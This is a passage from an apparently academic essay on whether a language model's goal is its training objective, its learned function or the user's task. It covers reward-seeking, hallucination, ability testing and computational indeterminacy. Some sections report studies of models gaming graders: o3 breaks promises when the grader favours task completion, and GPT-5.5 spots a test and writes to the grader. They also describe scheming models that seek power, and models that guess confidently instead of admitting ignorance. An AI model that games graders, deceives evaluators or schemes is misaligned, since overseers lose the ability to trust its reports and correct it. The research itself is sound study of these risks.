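| Stage of the o3 run | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap in log-odds |
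|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column applies the formula to the percentages. Log-odds make the rates easier to compare, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result.

This is good evidence that the late model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, which the selection target alone could not have shown. It doesn't show why the model cared about the grader. A model might want approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid being retrained, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, so a model could seek reward when coding but not in ordinary conversation. These results don't cover the further training that the released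 o3 received.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checked answers, and not finding the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking, but the result is a reason not to generalise from one company's model.

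### How a trait spreads

Reinforcement learning can also spread behaviour that the reward never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which Grafen used for genes, with responses in place of organisms. Let s be a score for how strongly a response shows some trait, and let ω, which plays the part of fitness, be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Only the covariance term matters for a trait that one can read off the response, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The change in the average level of such a trait is

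ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Suppose 20% of answers follow a user's hint and that an update makes those answers 1.5 times as likely. The other answers must become 0.875 times as likely for the probabilities to sum to 1. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.1, so the share of answers that follow the hint rises to 30%.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint in each prompt, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model eventually followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. This makes sense for a model that is bad at arithmetic, because guessing among four options earns a reward 25% of the time, while following a hint that is right half the time earns one 50% of the time.

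As in CoinRun, the model learned a behavior that correlated with reward and continued it when the correlation no longer held. The experiment does not support saying that the model aimed to please the user, as someone who saw only the test might say, or that it aimed at correct answers, as someone who saw only the training might. The equation also accounts for change more than it predicts it, because calculating ω requires the updated model.

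Predicting whether reward-seeking will spread requires knowing what gives it an advantage. *Physics of RL* presents a deliberately simple model in which each response either reasons about the grader or relies on skill at the task. Both approaches improve with practice and can in principle reach a perfect score. In this model, reward-seeking spreads only while it gets more reward than task skill does.

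For example, suppose that one response in a thousand initially includes reasoning about the grader, and each round of training multiplies the odds of such reasoning by 1.1. If the skill catches up after 40 rounds, reward-seeking reaches about 4% of responses; if it takes 100 rounds, about 93%. These invented numbers show why varied training could matter. When developers spread the same amount of training over many kinds of task, each specialised skill gets less practice, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards may get practice on all of them.

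The conclusion assumes that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. A commenter pointed out that some ordinary skills, such as arithmetic, transfer very well. The model also assumes that getting better at a task doesn't help a response that reasons about the grader, an assumption its author considers unrealistic.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) takes a more general approach. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that divides the change in a trait's frequency into the contributions of separate training pressures, and tests it on several training set-ups. The framework likewise predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. If this is right, we cannot tell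 from the selection target alone whether a model comes to aim at reward, because two training runs that reward correct answers in the same way could differ in how varied their tasks are.

### Different motivations with the same training behaviour

Reward-seeking is only one of the motivations that training could favour. Alex Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the principle that a pattern of thought gains influence if it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it. Mallen considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. Several very different motivations would lead such an agent to collect as much reward as possible:

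| Motivation | Why the agent earns reward in training | What it would do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | It wants reward | Probably keep doing whatever seems likely to earn reward |
| Influence-seeking | It wants training to preserve its influence on the model's behaviour | Probably keep doing whatever preserves that influence |
| Scheming | It wants some later outcome, such as more paperclips, and has to get through training first | Try to gain power |
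| A kludge | It has many narrow preferences that together score well | Depends on the preferences |

The motivation the developers intended may be missing from such a list. If ignoring instructions lets an agent pass more tests, an agent that always follows them will earn less reward. This makes the intended motivation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because training doesn't reach the optimum and the model's dispositions before reinforcement learning also matter. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that people who worry only about reward-seeking overlook closely related motivations that are at least as plausible.

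Mallen gives a reason to doubt that a capable model will remain a kludge of narrow preferences. Those preferences may not apply to an unfamiliar task, while a model that already pursues reward in general can work out what to do. Training would then strengthen the general motivation. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one preference for each kind could be enough.

Mallen uses "motivation" for a description that helps predict what a model does, without claiming that anything inside the model has the form of a desire. So these motivations are not necessarily aims in the sense used here. Mallen warns in a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, that the account leaves out the effect of a model reflecting on its own motivations, which might matter more than selection.

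### What each view allows one to say

On the objective view, we can say what training selected a model for, and we can expect it to behave in ways that scored well in training when its inputs are similar to those it was trained on. But we can't say what it aims at, because all the motivations in Mallen's list fit the same objective, as did both ways of playing CoinRun.

The function view seems better suited to describing a model's goals, because the learned function includes the model's response to every possible prompt, including prompts about changed graders and missing tests. A complete description of that function would let us identify the goal that the model's behaviour appears to serve, which Hubinger and colleagues call its behavioural objective. But, as with the planned rhyme, the function alone would not show whether the network represents an outcome and plans for it. The o3 experiment,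 like the one on orbits and forces, also involved further training, so a single function does not describe it fully.

On the task view, the goal of a translation is to convey what the letter means. This is a goal in Marr's sense and gives us a standard for judging the result, but the model may not be trying to meet that standard. A model that translates well because it expects a grader to check its work has produced the same translation as one that aims at accuracy. The promise experiment also shows that a user's request can contain more than one standard. The model that broke its promise may have written a correct program, so the task view can count the broken promise as a failure only if the task includes keeping it.

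To choose between attributions, researchers need situations where the attributions predict different actions. For example, a model repairing a program might learn that half of the tests no longer affect its score. A model that only has a habit of making tests pass will keep working on all of them. One that aims at reward will stop working on that half. One that aims to give the user a working program will keep working on any test that checks something the user needs.

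Developers can also run what Mallen calls an honest test, in which they credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even if this leads the developers to correct it before release. An influence-seeker should refuse, to avoid correction. A model that really objects to the harm should also refuse, so a refusal would be harder to interpret than an acceptance.

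Such tests work only if the model believes what it reads. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, recognised a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code in the user's style. They therefore changed beliefs through training instead of through the prompt.

Evidence from inside a network can help when behaviour is ambiguous. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader, and that suppressing the representation's influence changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is evidence that the representation guides what the model does, which it must do to count as an aim. The finding would not distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, since both have reason to keep track of the grader. Their behaviour should differ once they believe that nobody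 can correct them, but developers can't safely put a powerful model in that position.

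## What each answer implies about competence and error

Suppose a base model has to continue an obituary that breaks off after "was born on". The person appears nowhere in its training text, and nothing favours one date over another. The model minimises its expected loss by giving each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which makes that loss ln 365, or about 5.9 nats. Software that samples from these probabilities will print a specific date, such as "7 March", and will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

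On the objective view, the model has done well. A model that instead put 90% of its probability on "a date I do not know" would have a loss of about 8.2 nats, because obituaries give a date at that point. On the function view, "7 March" is an output that the weights allow, as any output would be. On the task view, the model has given a false answer to a reader who wanted to know the birthday.

The standard also changes with later training:

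| Standard | "7 March", which is false | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting obituaries | As good a draw as any other date | Poor, because obituaries rarely continue this way |
| A test with one point per right answer | No point, but a guess had some chance of one | No point, and no chance of one |
| The learned function | An output like any other | An output like any other |
| A user who needs the date | Wrong and misleading | Unhelpful but true |

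### Why prediction and grading produce confident errors

Researchers call a plausible false statement like this one a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argued that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to questions and answers, and also explained why later training doesn't remove the problem.

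They compare producing true statements with recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Half the items in an imaginary test are valid statements from the training text, and half are random errors. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If m is the share of items it misjudges, then

error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

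A model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements. The first correction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, δ, is the difference between how often statements with probabilities above the threshold appear in the training text and in the model's output. It is small after ordinary pretraining, because otherwise scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss.

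The inequality holds because each kind of misjudgement adds to the error rate. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. If it rejects true statements that make up, say, a tenth of the text, a model with a small δ must assign about a tenth of its probability to statements below the threshold. When few of those statements are true, they can account for only a little of this probability, so most of it goes to errors. The factor of two appears because true and false statements each make up half the test.

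For the unknown birthday, the error rate is almost exactly the minimum the inequality allows. There is one right date and 364 wrong ones, and each has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The model therefore rejects every date and misclassifies only the true half of the test, so m is 1/2. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the actual rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%.

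For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the share of facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate relies on an idea from Alan Turing. If two of ten mentions in a sample are of people who appear only once, the chance that the next mention is of someone new is roughly two in ten.

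Hallucination is not inevitable for every system. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise prints "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it predicts text very badly. The argument applies to any model fitted to the distribution of a body of text, whether or not the model predicts one token at a time. It therefore supports a broad form of the objective view, in which matching the text matters more than the order in which a model produces it.

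Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit. When "I don't know" scores 0, an answer with a 30% chance of being right still scores 0.3 points on average. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t at 0.75 the deduction is 3 points, so the same answer scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average.

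The statistical half of this argument is a theorem, while the half about grading is a plausible claim about what developers aim for. Current models differ widely in how often they guess. For the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in November 2026, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of the questions correctly. In late October the firm had reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

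Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, and one guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest while the other does so on 4%. Both score 50 on accuracy alone. If each mistake loses a point, the first scores about 20 and the second 48. Pretraining alone can't explain this difference, because both models began by predicting text, so developers evidently have a lot of control over guessing.

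A model may have little confidence in an answer that sounds confident. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time without hedging. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes one way to measure a model's confidence, which is to ask repeatedly and see how often the answer stays the same. By that measure, DeepSeek-V3 had little confidence in any of the dates. Other methods ask the model for a percentage or read the probability it gives to "True". Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but doubt that these methods reliably detect them.

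### Ability as success when trying

If what counts as an error depends on a standard, so does competence. The obvious way to measure competence is by how often a model meets that standard. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* counts a problem as within a model's ability when the model's chance of solving it is above a fixed margin, which excludes lucky guesses.

A success rate can still overstate or understate what a model is able to do. If a user types "Answer 622.4 to everything I ask" and then repeatedly asks for 328 degrees Celsius in Fahrenheit, the model will be right every time without converting anything. Memorised test answers have the same effect. An assistant that refuses to explain how to build a bomb scores zero on that task, but it may still be able to explain it.

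Philosophers have long analysed a person's ability as what the person would do if they tried. On a version of this analysis adapted to language models, a model can do a task if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. A model "tries" in this sense when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, which requires no will or desire.

We can test this by changing the input. If the model is converting temperatures, changing 328 to 329 should change the answer to 624.2, while rewording the request should leave it at 622.4. The model that was told to repeat 622.4 fails the first part of the test, so its right answers don't show that it can convert temperatures. A refusal isn't an attempt at the conversion either, so it isn't evidence of inability. On this account, training an assistant to refuse can change how often it attempts a task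 without changing its ability to do it.

The test applies to GPT-4's cipher mistake, in which it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Anyone decoding the message would need the one enciphered letter that separates the two words, but GPT-4 presumably would have written "changed" whichever of the two letters was there. Its output at that word is therefore better explained as likely text than as decoding. This counts against its ability to decode only if one calls it a failed attempt at decoding rather than no attempt.

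That is also the account's main weakness, because a defender could excuse any failure as a case of not trying. Researchers can limit this by fixing the test before they see the outputs, and by distrusting claims of ability when a model "tries" on only a few inputs. The test doesn't work for some tasks, such as translation, where nearly every change to the text matters and there are few irrelevant changes to make. And if training removed every prompt that could lead a model to attempt something, it would be hard to say what the model would do if it tried.

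On the objective view, a base model only ever tries to predict text, and a user gets a translation by writing a prompt that a translation is likely to follow. A bad translation may then be a successful attempt at predicting text. The learned function includes the model's response to every altered input, so it supplies all the data for the test, but the task is needed to determine which alterations are relevant. The conditional account therefore fits the task view best, though "trying" in this sense is weaker than having an aim.

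### Prompts and auxiliary failures

The words "there are conditions in which" make ability much easier to establish than inability, because one successful prompt can show that a model has an ability, but no number of failed prompts can prove that it lacks one. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, draws this conclusion from the simulator account. On his reading, "language models can" do something means that researchers have found a simulated entity that can, and "cannot" means only that they have failed to find one. This is a useful warning but too generous a definition, because after a long and varied search, failure to find a successful prompt is good evidence that none exists, or at least that no user will come across one.

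In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against treating every failure on a test as a lack of the competence being tested. The cause may be auxiliary. For example, a child who can add may fail a written arithmetic test because they can't read the instructions. A language model might fail because of the form of the question or a lack of room for intermediate steps.

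Kalai and colleagues describe a case of this kind, in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The tokenizer splits the word into "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so the network never receives the separate letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Identifying the letters seems to have been harder than counting them.

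It isn't always clear what is auxiliary, however. The tokenizer is auxiliary if the question is whether a model can count, but not if someone needs the model to count letters, because the tokenizer comes with the model. The task view allows both descriptions, "counts things" and "counts letters in typed words", and V3 might have the first ability but lack the second.

### Ceilings and floors

A single score can also obscure how a model's correct answers are distributed. Two models could each score 70%, one by answering 70% of the questions correctly in every wording, the other by answering every question correctly in only 70% of its wordings. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) separates these cases by testing models on typically seven to ten versions of each question across six benchmarks. It compares ordinary accuracy with the share of questions that a model answers correctly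 in at least one wording.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to leading models. Their 544 prompts come in families of four close variants and are easy for most people. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, and in every family they succeeded at least once in four. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

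Part of the fall comes simply from requiring more correct answers in a row. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each try, independently of the others, gets four in a row right about 89% of the time and sixteen in a row about 61% of the time. The lower figure shows how much a small error rate matters to someone who needs every answer to be right, but it needn't reflect a separate weakness. Results on these prompts also overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers built each family of prompts from a question that at least one model had already got wrong.

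Kelly and colleagues call the best a model can do its ceiling and what it does dependably its floor. The conditional account of ability is mostly about the ceiling, since it lets researchers look for favourable conditions, although it requires the model to succeed reliably under them. The ceiling may be enough for a user who can check the answer and try again, but someone who connects a model to a payment system needs it to perform dependably.

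The function view helps locate the source of the inconsistency. If a model answers the same prompt differently on two occasions, the cause is usually random sampling. If it handles one variant and fails another, the function itself treats the two inputs differently. More reasoning before answering helped with text and symbols, but much less with pictures, where 73% of the wrong answers occurred. This suggests many of the remaining errors begin with misreading the image, which further reasoning would not correct.

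### "It only predicts tokens"

People often infer a lack of competence directly from the training objective, without testing anything. Højer gives a careful version of the argument, about reasoning:

1. To reason is to think logically and systematically.
2. A language model maps each context to probabilities for the next token, and training fits those probabilities to a body of text.
3. Nothing in this objective forces the model to respect logic. It may answer differently when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning.
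4. Any logic in its output therefore reflects regularities in the text.
5. So the model makes statistical inferences and doesn't genuinely reason.

Højer proposes measuring the third point. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for one wording and 0.7 for an equivalent one, its sensitivity to the wording is 0.2, and a perfectly logical system would score 0. This measures consistency well, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. An objective that doesn't enforce logic may still produce a network that mostly follows it, as the small network that learned modular addition did. A program that proves theorems flawlessly is also a mapping from inputs to outputs. Psychologists have shown that people's choices change when the same options are worded differently, and we don't conclude from this that people can't reason.

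A stronger version adds that a system which only predicts text can't discover anything, because it can only rearrange what people have written. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). According to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, that later model also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

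The stronger version is therefore false. No one had written down the answer, so the model could not have copied it. Luck is not a serious explanation either, because a machine that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 would produce a particular 1,000-token proof on average once in 10^4,000 attempts.

The argument went wrong by using "predicts tokens" in two senses. If the phrase means that the model outputs probabilities for tokens, it is true but sets no limit on what the tokens can express. Kalai and colleagues remark that, statistically, this matters no more than people speaking one word at a time. If the phrase means that developers trained the model only to match existing text, it is false of models that have also had reinforcement learning. Even for a base model, the limit doesn't follow, because predicting text well may require abilities that its writers lacked.

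Højer's narrower claim partly holds, because it is about the process rather than the result. A correct proof shows that its conclusion follows, but not how the network found the proof, whether by something like a mathematician's insight or by trying many approaches and discarding most. Someone who defines reasoning by the process can still deny that the model reasons, but this denial no longer supports any prediction about which problems the model will fail to solve.

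To find out whether the model understands its proof, researchers could test whether it can use the idea behind the proof on related problems, or whether it can explain which assumptions the proof needs and what happens without them. The network that predicted orbits almost perfectly did badly when researchers asked it for forces, and a model that produces one impressive proof could have a similar gap.

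## Whether one system can have several correct descriptions

A base model that writes an obituary with a made-up birthday has predicted obituaries well but misled its reader. Both judgements seem correct, so we may not need to choose between the training objective and the task. That depends on whether a system can have more than one correct description at the computational level.

### Four positions

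Monism is the view that one system can't have several correct descriptions. Matthew Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* comes close to monism because it treats next-token prediction as what a language model computes and looks for the missing theory one level down.

Pluralists hold that several descriptions can be correct because they answer different questions. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber are pluralists, since they count a post-trained model as both a next-token predictor and an adviser. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls Marr's scheme a leaky abstraction when applied to language models, because researchers must justify where they draw the line between levels. Angelou's proposal is pragmatist, inspired by the philosophy of cognitive neuroscience. A pragmatist can draw that line to suit the purpose of an investigation, so an engineer who wants to predict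 failures and a translator who wants to judge the results may draw it in different places.

In *Marr's Three Levels*, McClamrock (1991) argues that levels form a hierarchy, in which what a system computes at one level is a step in how it does something larger.

A model's computation may also be indeterminate. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, use this term when a physical system could be computing any of several functions and there is no fact of the matter about which one it is. A pluralist says that a model both predicts text and translates, whereas someone who thinks its computation is indeterminate says there is no answer to which of the two it is really doing.

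Kelly says that a "middle-level" theory is missing, one that would reconcile three descriptions of language models, as sequence predictors, as collections of circuits and as something like a mind. Kelly thinks their defenders disagree about which level to describe, not about the facts. The proposed middle-level description is that a model compresses the patterns of human writing and generates new text from what it has stored. Compression keeps patterns that recur across many texts but loses the connection between a particular statement and the evidence for it. A model can therefore write something that looks like a citation but has no source.

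Kelly presents this as a sketch of what a theory would have to explain, like the one Sadi Carnot gave for heat engines before statistical mechanics existed. The sketch may help unify accounts of how models work, but it doesn't help decide whether the computational level is the training objective or the task, because a compressed store of text could serve either.

### Steps within steps

One can describe a computer by its logic gates, its machine code, the Lisp program it is running or the accounting job it is doing. In McClamrock's example, a Lisp instruction fetches the first item on a list, which in a program that handles exam results may be the name of the student with the highest mark. McClamrock argues that only research on a particular system can reveal how many such levels it has. At each level, one can ask what the structure is, what its parts contribute to the whole, and how its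 basic operations work.

McClamrock used this to argue that neither side had to be wrong in a 1985 dispute among psychologists over whether neural networks or more traditional models belonged at Marr's algorithmic level. A neural network might carry out the basic steps of a traditional model. The dispute over what belongs at the top level for language models could be resolved in a similar way.

Prediction and translation can each be a step in the other. A network has to translate in order to predict a page containing a French letter and its English version, and it has to predict tokens in order to translate the letter for a user.

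McClamrock distinguishes two ways of changing a description. One is to change the size of the unit, for example from a single token to a whole letter. The other is to keep the size and describe the unit by its place in something larger. In a carburettor, the same air valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Likewise, "a likely next token" and "the next word of the translation" can describe the same output, the first by its relation to the training text and the second by its relation to the user's letter. Neither is a part of the other, so they don't belong on different levels of a single hierarchy.

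### A gate that computes two functions

The best-known argument that a physical system can compute several functions at once concerns a simple electronic gate, which Shagrir describes in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. The gate has two inputs and one output, and it distinguishes low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6) and high (7–10) voltages. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

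To treat the gate as a logic gate, which works with only 0 and 1, we have to group the middle range with one of the others:

| Inputs | Output | Middle grouped with low, as 0 | Middle grouped with high, as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, middle | Middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, low | Middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
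| Middle, low | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Function | | AND | OR |

Swapping the inputs makes no difference, so the table leaves out the reversed cases. Both groupings are consistent and use the voltages that the gate responds to.

Larger devices can have the same property. Shagrir adds another gate, whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If both gates receive two high inputs, the original gate gives high and the new one gives middle. If middle counts as 0, the output is 10, which is 2 in binary, and the pair of gates has added 1 and 1. If middle counts as 1, the output is 11, and the device is two OR gates.

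Shagrir's argument then runs as follows:

1. A physical system can implement several functions at the same time.
2. Which of them we count as its computation can change with the context. The pair of gates computes addition when someone uses it to add, and something else when someone uses it for a job that needs two ORs.
3. So something other than the device's internal physical properties must select the function.
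4. What selects it is, at least in part, what the device's states represent.

One objection to the second step is that the gate really computes the three-valued function, and that AND and OR are just simplifications of it. Shagrir replies by imagining two people adding numbers, one with the three-voltage device and the other with an ordinary two-voltage adder. We want to say that both devices compute the same thing, but the three-valued description fits only one of them.

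### How the surroundings select a function

Suppose a factory connects the original gate to two buttons, each of which sends 9 volts when pressed and 0 volts otherwise. If a worker presses only one, the output is in the middle range, say 5 volts. A metal press that closes only above 7 volts will close only when both buttons are down, which keeps the worker's hands out of the way. An alarm bell that rings above 3.5 volts will ring when either button is down. We can explain the metal press's behavior by describing the gate as AND, and the bell's by describing the same gate as OR.

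Shagrir would say that the voltages represent different things in the two cases. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers a similar example by denying that representation is needed. She argues that the outside facts that matter are causal, and that specifying how the gate responds to each voltage fully determines its computational description. The press and the bell support her claim about outside facts, since we can state their thresholds without saying what any voltage represents. But the gate responds identically in both cases, so its responses can't explain why AND is the useful description in one and OR in the other.

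Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, show that a device can have several correct descriptions even without a middle voltage range. A two-voltage gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes AND if high stands for 1, and OR if high stands for 0. Some functions, such as NOT, stay the same when we swap 0 and 1, but they become rarer as the number of inputs grows, from a quarter of two-input functions to one in 65,536 five-input functions. Devices with continuous signals can also have several correct descriptions. A box that turns inputs of 1 and 2 volts into an output of 3 volts is adding if the voltages stand for 1, 2 and 3, but it is multiplying 10 by 100 to get 1,000 if each voltage stands for a power of ten.

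On their account, a scientist who says that part of a brain computes one of these functions therefore has to take an extra step and explain why it isn't the other. They take an example from research on a neurone that helps locusts escape from approaching objects. One region of the cell adds its inputs. Other parts roughly take logarithms of the signals before they arrive and exponentiate the sum afterwards, so the cell as a whole multiplies:

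e^(ln a + ln b) = a × b.

Fresco and colleagues say the surrounding structures "tap off" multiplication, but they don't conclude that the region only multiplies, because another structure could use the plain sum. The surrounding structures may also have several descriptions. If so, researchers may be able to say only what one part computes given what the others compute. Fresco and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, and they speculate that brains save resources by using one structure for several jobs.

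### What the gate shows about language models

A language model outputs a list of numbers, and the tokenizer's table determines which token each position in the list stands for, such as "letter" or "book". If someone shuffled the table, the same arithmetic would produce gibberish. So the arithmetic alone doesn't make a network a predictor of English, although its training and its use both give us reason to choose the same table.

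The description also depends on how we group the outputs. Suppose people who convert 328 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit write "622.4" in 20% of cases, "622.4 °F" in 60%, "It's 622.4 degrees" in 15% and something wrong in 5%. A model gives these answers probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. As a prediction of text, this is about 0.23 nats worse than the best possible. For the conversion task, the three correct answers count as one, so the model is right 95% of the time, as often as people are. Grouping the answers removes the difference that the training loss penalises, much as grouping middle with high voltages removes the difference between 5 volts and 9 volts.

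The parallel supports the claim that facts inside a network don't determine which differences between outputs matter, but not the stronger claim that nothing determines whether a model predicts text or converts temperatures. AND and OR are rival groupings, so we can't use both for the same signal at once. The text and conversion descriptions can both be true of the same output, because the conversion description only groups together answers that the text description distinguishes. There are also facts outside the network about which quantity training reduced and what the user asked for.

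### Which view answers which question

If pluralism is right, the objective, function and task views should be good at answering different questions. We can check this with an ability such as decoding ciphers:

| Question | Objective view | Function view | Task view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does this ability exist? | **Yes.** Decoding lowered the loss or earned reward | No | In part, if developers trained the model for this task |
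| Why does this error pattern occur? | **Yes**, where errors follow the training text or the reward | No. It records the pattern | No, but it explains why these outputs are errors |
| What will the model output here? | Roughly. It says which cases should be harder | **Yes**, if someone runs the network | Only where the model is reliable |
| Is the output good? | Only as a prediction, or by the reward | No | **Yes** |

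No single view answers all four questions, which is the main argument for pluralism about language models. The table also shows why people on different sides often misunderstand each other: they are asking different questions. For example, McCoy and colleagues wanted to know where models would fail, while someone who needs a letter translated wants to know whether the translation is right.

A monist can accept the whole table and still object that only some of these questions belong to Marr's top level, which covers what a system computes and why. Running the network to find its next output gives neither in a useful form, so the learned function looks more like the behaviour to be explained than like an explanation. This objection seems right, but it doesn't rule out the objective or the task, because each can include both a what and a why. In the temperature task, the what is the conversion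 formula and the why is the relation between the two scales. For the objective, the what is the ideal next-token probabilities and the why is that the logarithmic loss rewards them. The monist needs a further reason to reject one of these descriptions.

### Whether pluralism permits any description

If several descriptions of a system can be correct, one may worry that any description could be. Research on the algorithms inside neural networks has produced a theorem to that effect.

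*Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats an algorithm as a description of a network if the two respond to interventions in the same way. Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. We run it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6. We then repeat the first run, but replace the part of the internal state that should hold 1 + 2 with the same part from the second run, which should hold 9. If our description is correct, the output changes from 6 to 12. *Parasite Features* (2026) states a strict version of this test, in which the network and the algorithm must agree for every pair of inputs.

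The test is easier to pass than it looks, because researchers choose how to translate between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. In practice, complicated translations achieved over 80% agreement even on untrained networks with random weights. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the same result as a new form of the old philosophical worry that every physical system implements every computation.

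If researchers allow only simple translations, such as linear ones, the theorem doesn't apply and a network no longer matches every algorithm. But this restriction relies on an assumption about how networks store information, and that assumption needs its own evidence. Simple methods can also leave more than one answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched a small network that computes XOR ("one or the other but not both") for circuits of logic gates that fitted its activity, and found 45,702 interpretations, most of them incompatible with one another. Researchers have no agreed way to choose among them. All of these circuits compute XOR, so the interpretations differ only over how the network computes it.

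McClamrock rejected "vapid eclecticism" and required an explanation at any level to approximate what the system does without burying the important processes in irrelevant detail. For language models, three constraints largely determine which descriptions meet this requirement.

A description of a system should predict what it does in new cases. The description "GPT-4 decodes shift ciphers" would have seemed correct to someone who tried only the common shifts, but the 2023 model failed on nearly all the others.

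A description of what a language model computes should also fit the model's training history. A language model heats the building it runs in, and an engineer can predict the heat accurately and change it by altering the workload. But training did not select the weights for producing heat, so heating is a side effect and not what the model computes. McClamrock similarly points out that someone who mistook the heart for a noisemaker would study the resonance of its chambers.

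A description that mentions inner steps should also match what happens when researchers intervene on the network. For example, the results of deleting components from the network that learned addition modulo 113 count against describing it as looking up its answers in a table.

The constraints don't all have the same force. If a description strictly had to fit the training history, drafting contracts wouldn't count as something a model does unless it had been trained to do it, even if it drafted them reliably and lawyers used it for nothing else. The training history is essential for explaining why a model has an ability, but a lawyer can ignore it when checking whether a contract is sound. Together, the constraints exclude most possible descriptions but leave more than one.

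### When the descriptions disagree

Two descriptions that pass these tests can still make different predictions. Given the enciphered message about chanted names, a system that decodes the cipher should write "chanted", and one that writes likely text should write "changed". Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 messages like this, each with an unlikely right answer and a likely wrong one, and the model gets 30 right. The description "it decodes the cipher" predicts 100 right answers, and "it writes likely text" predicts about 0.

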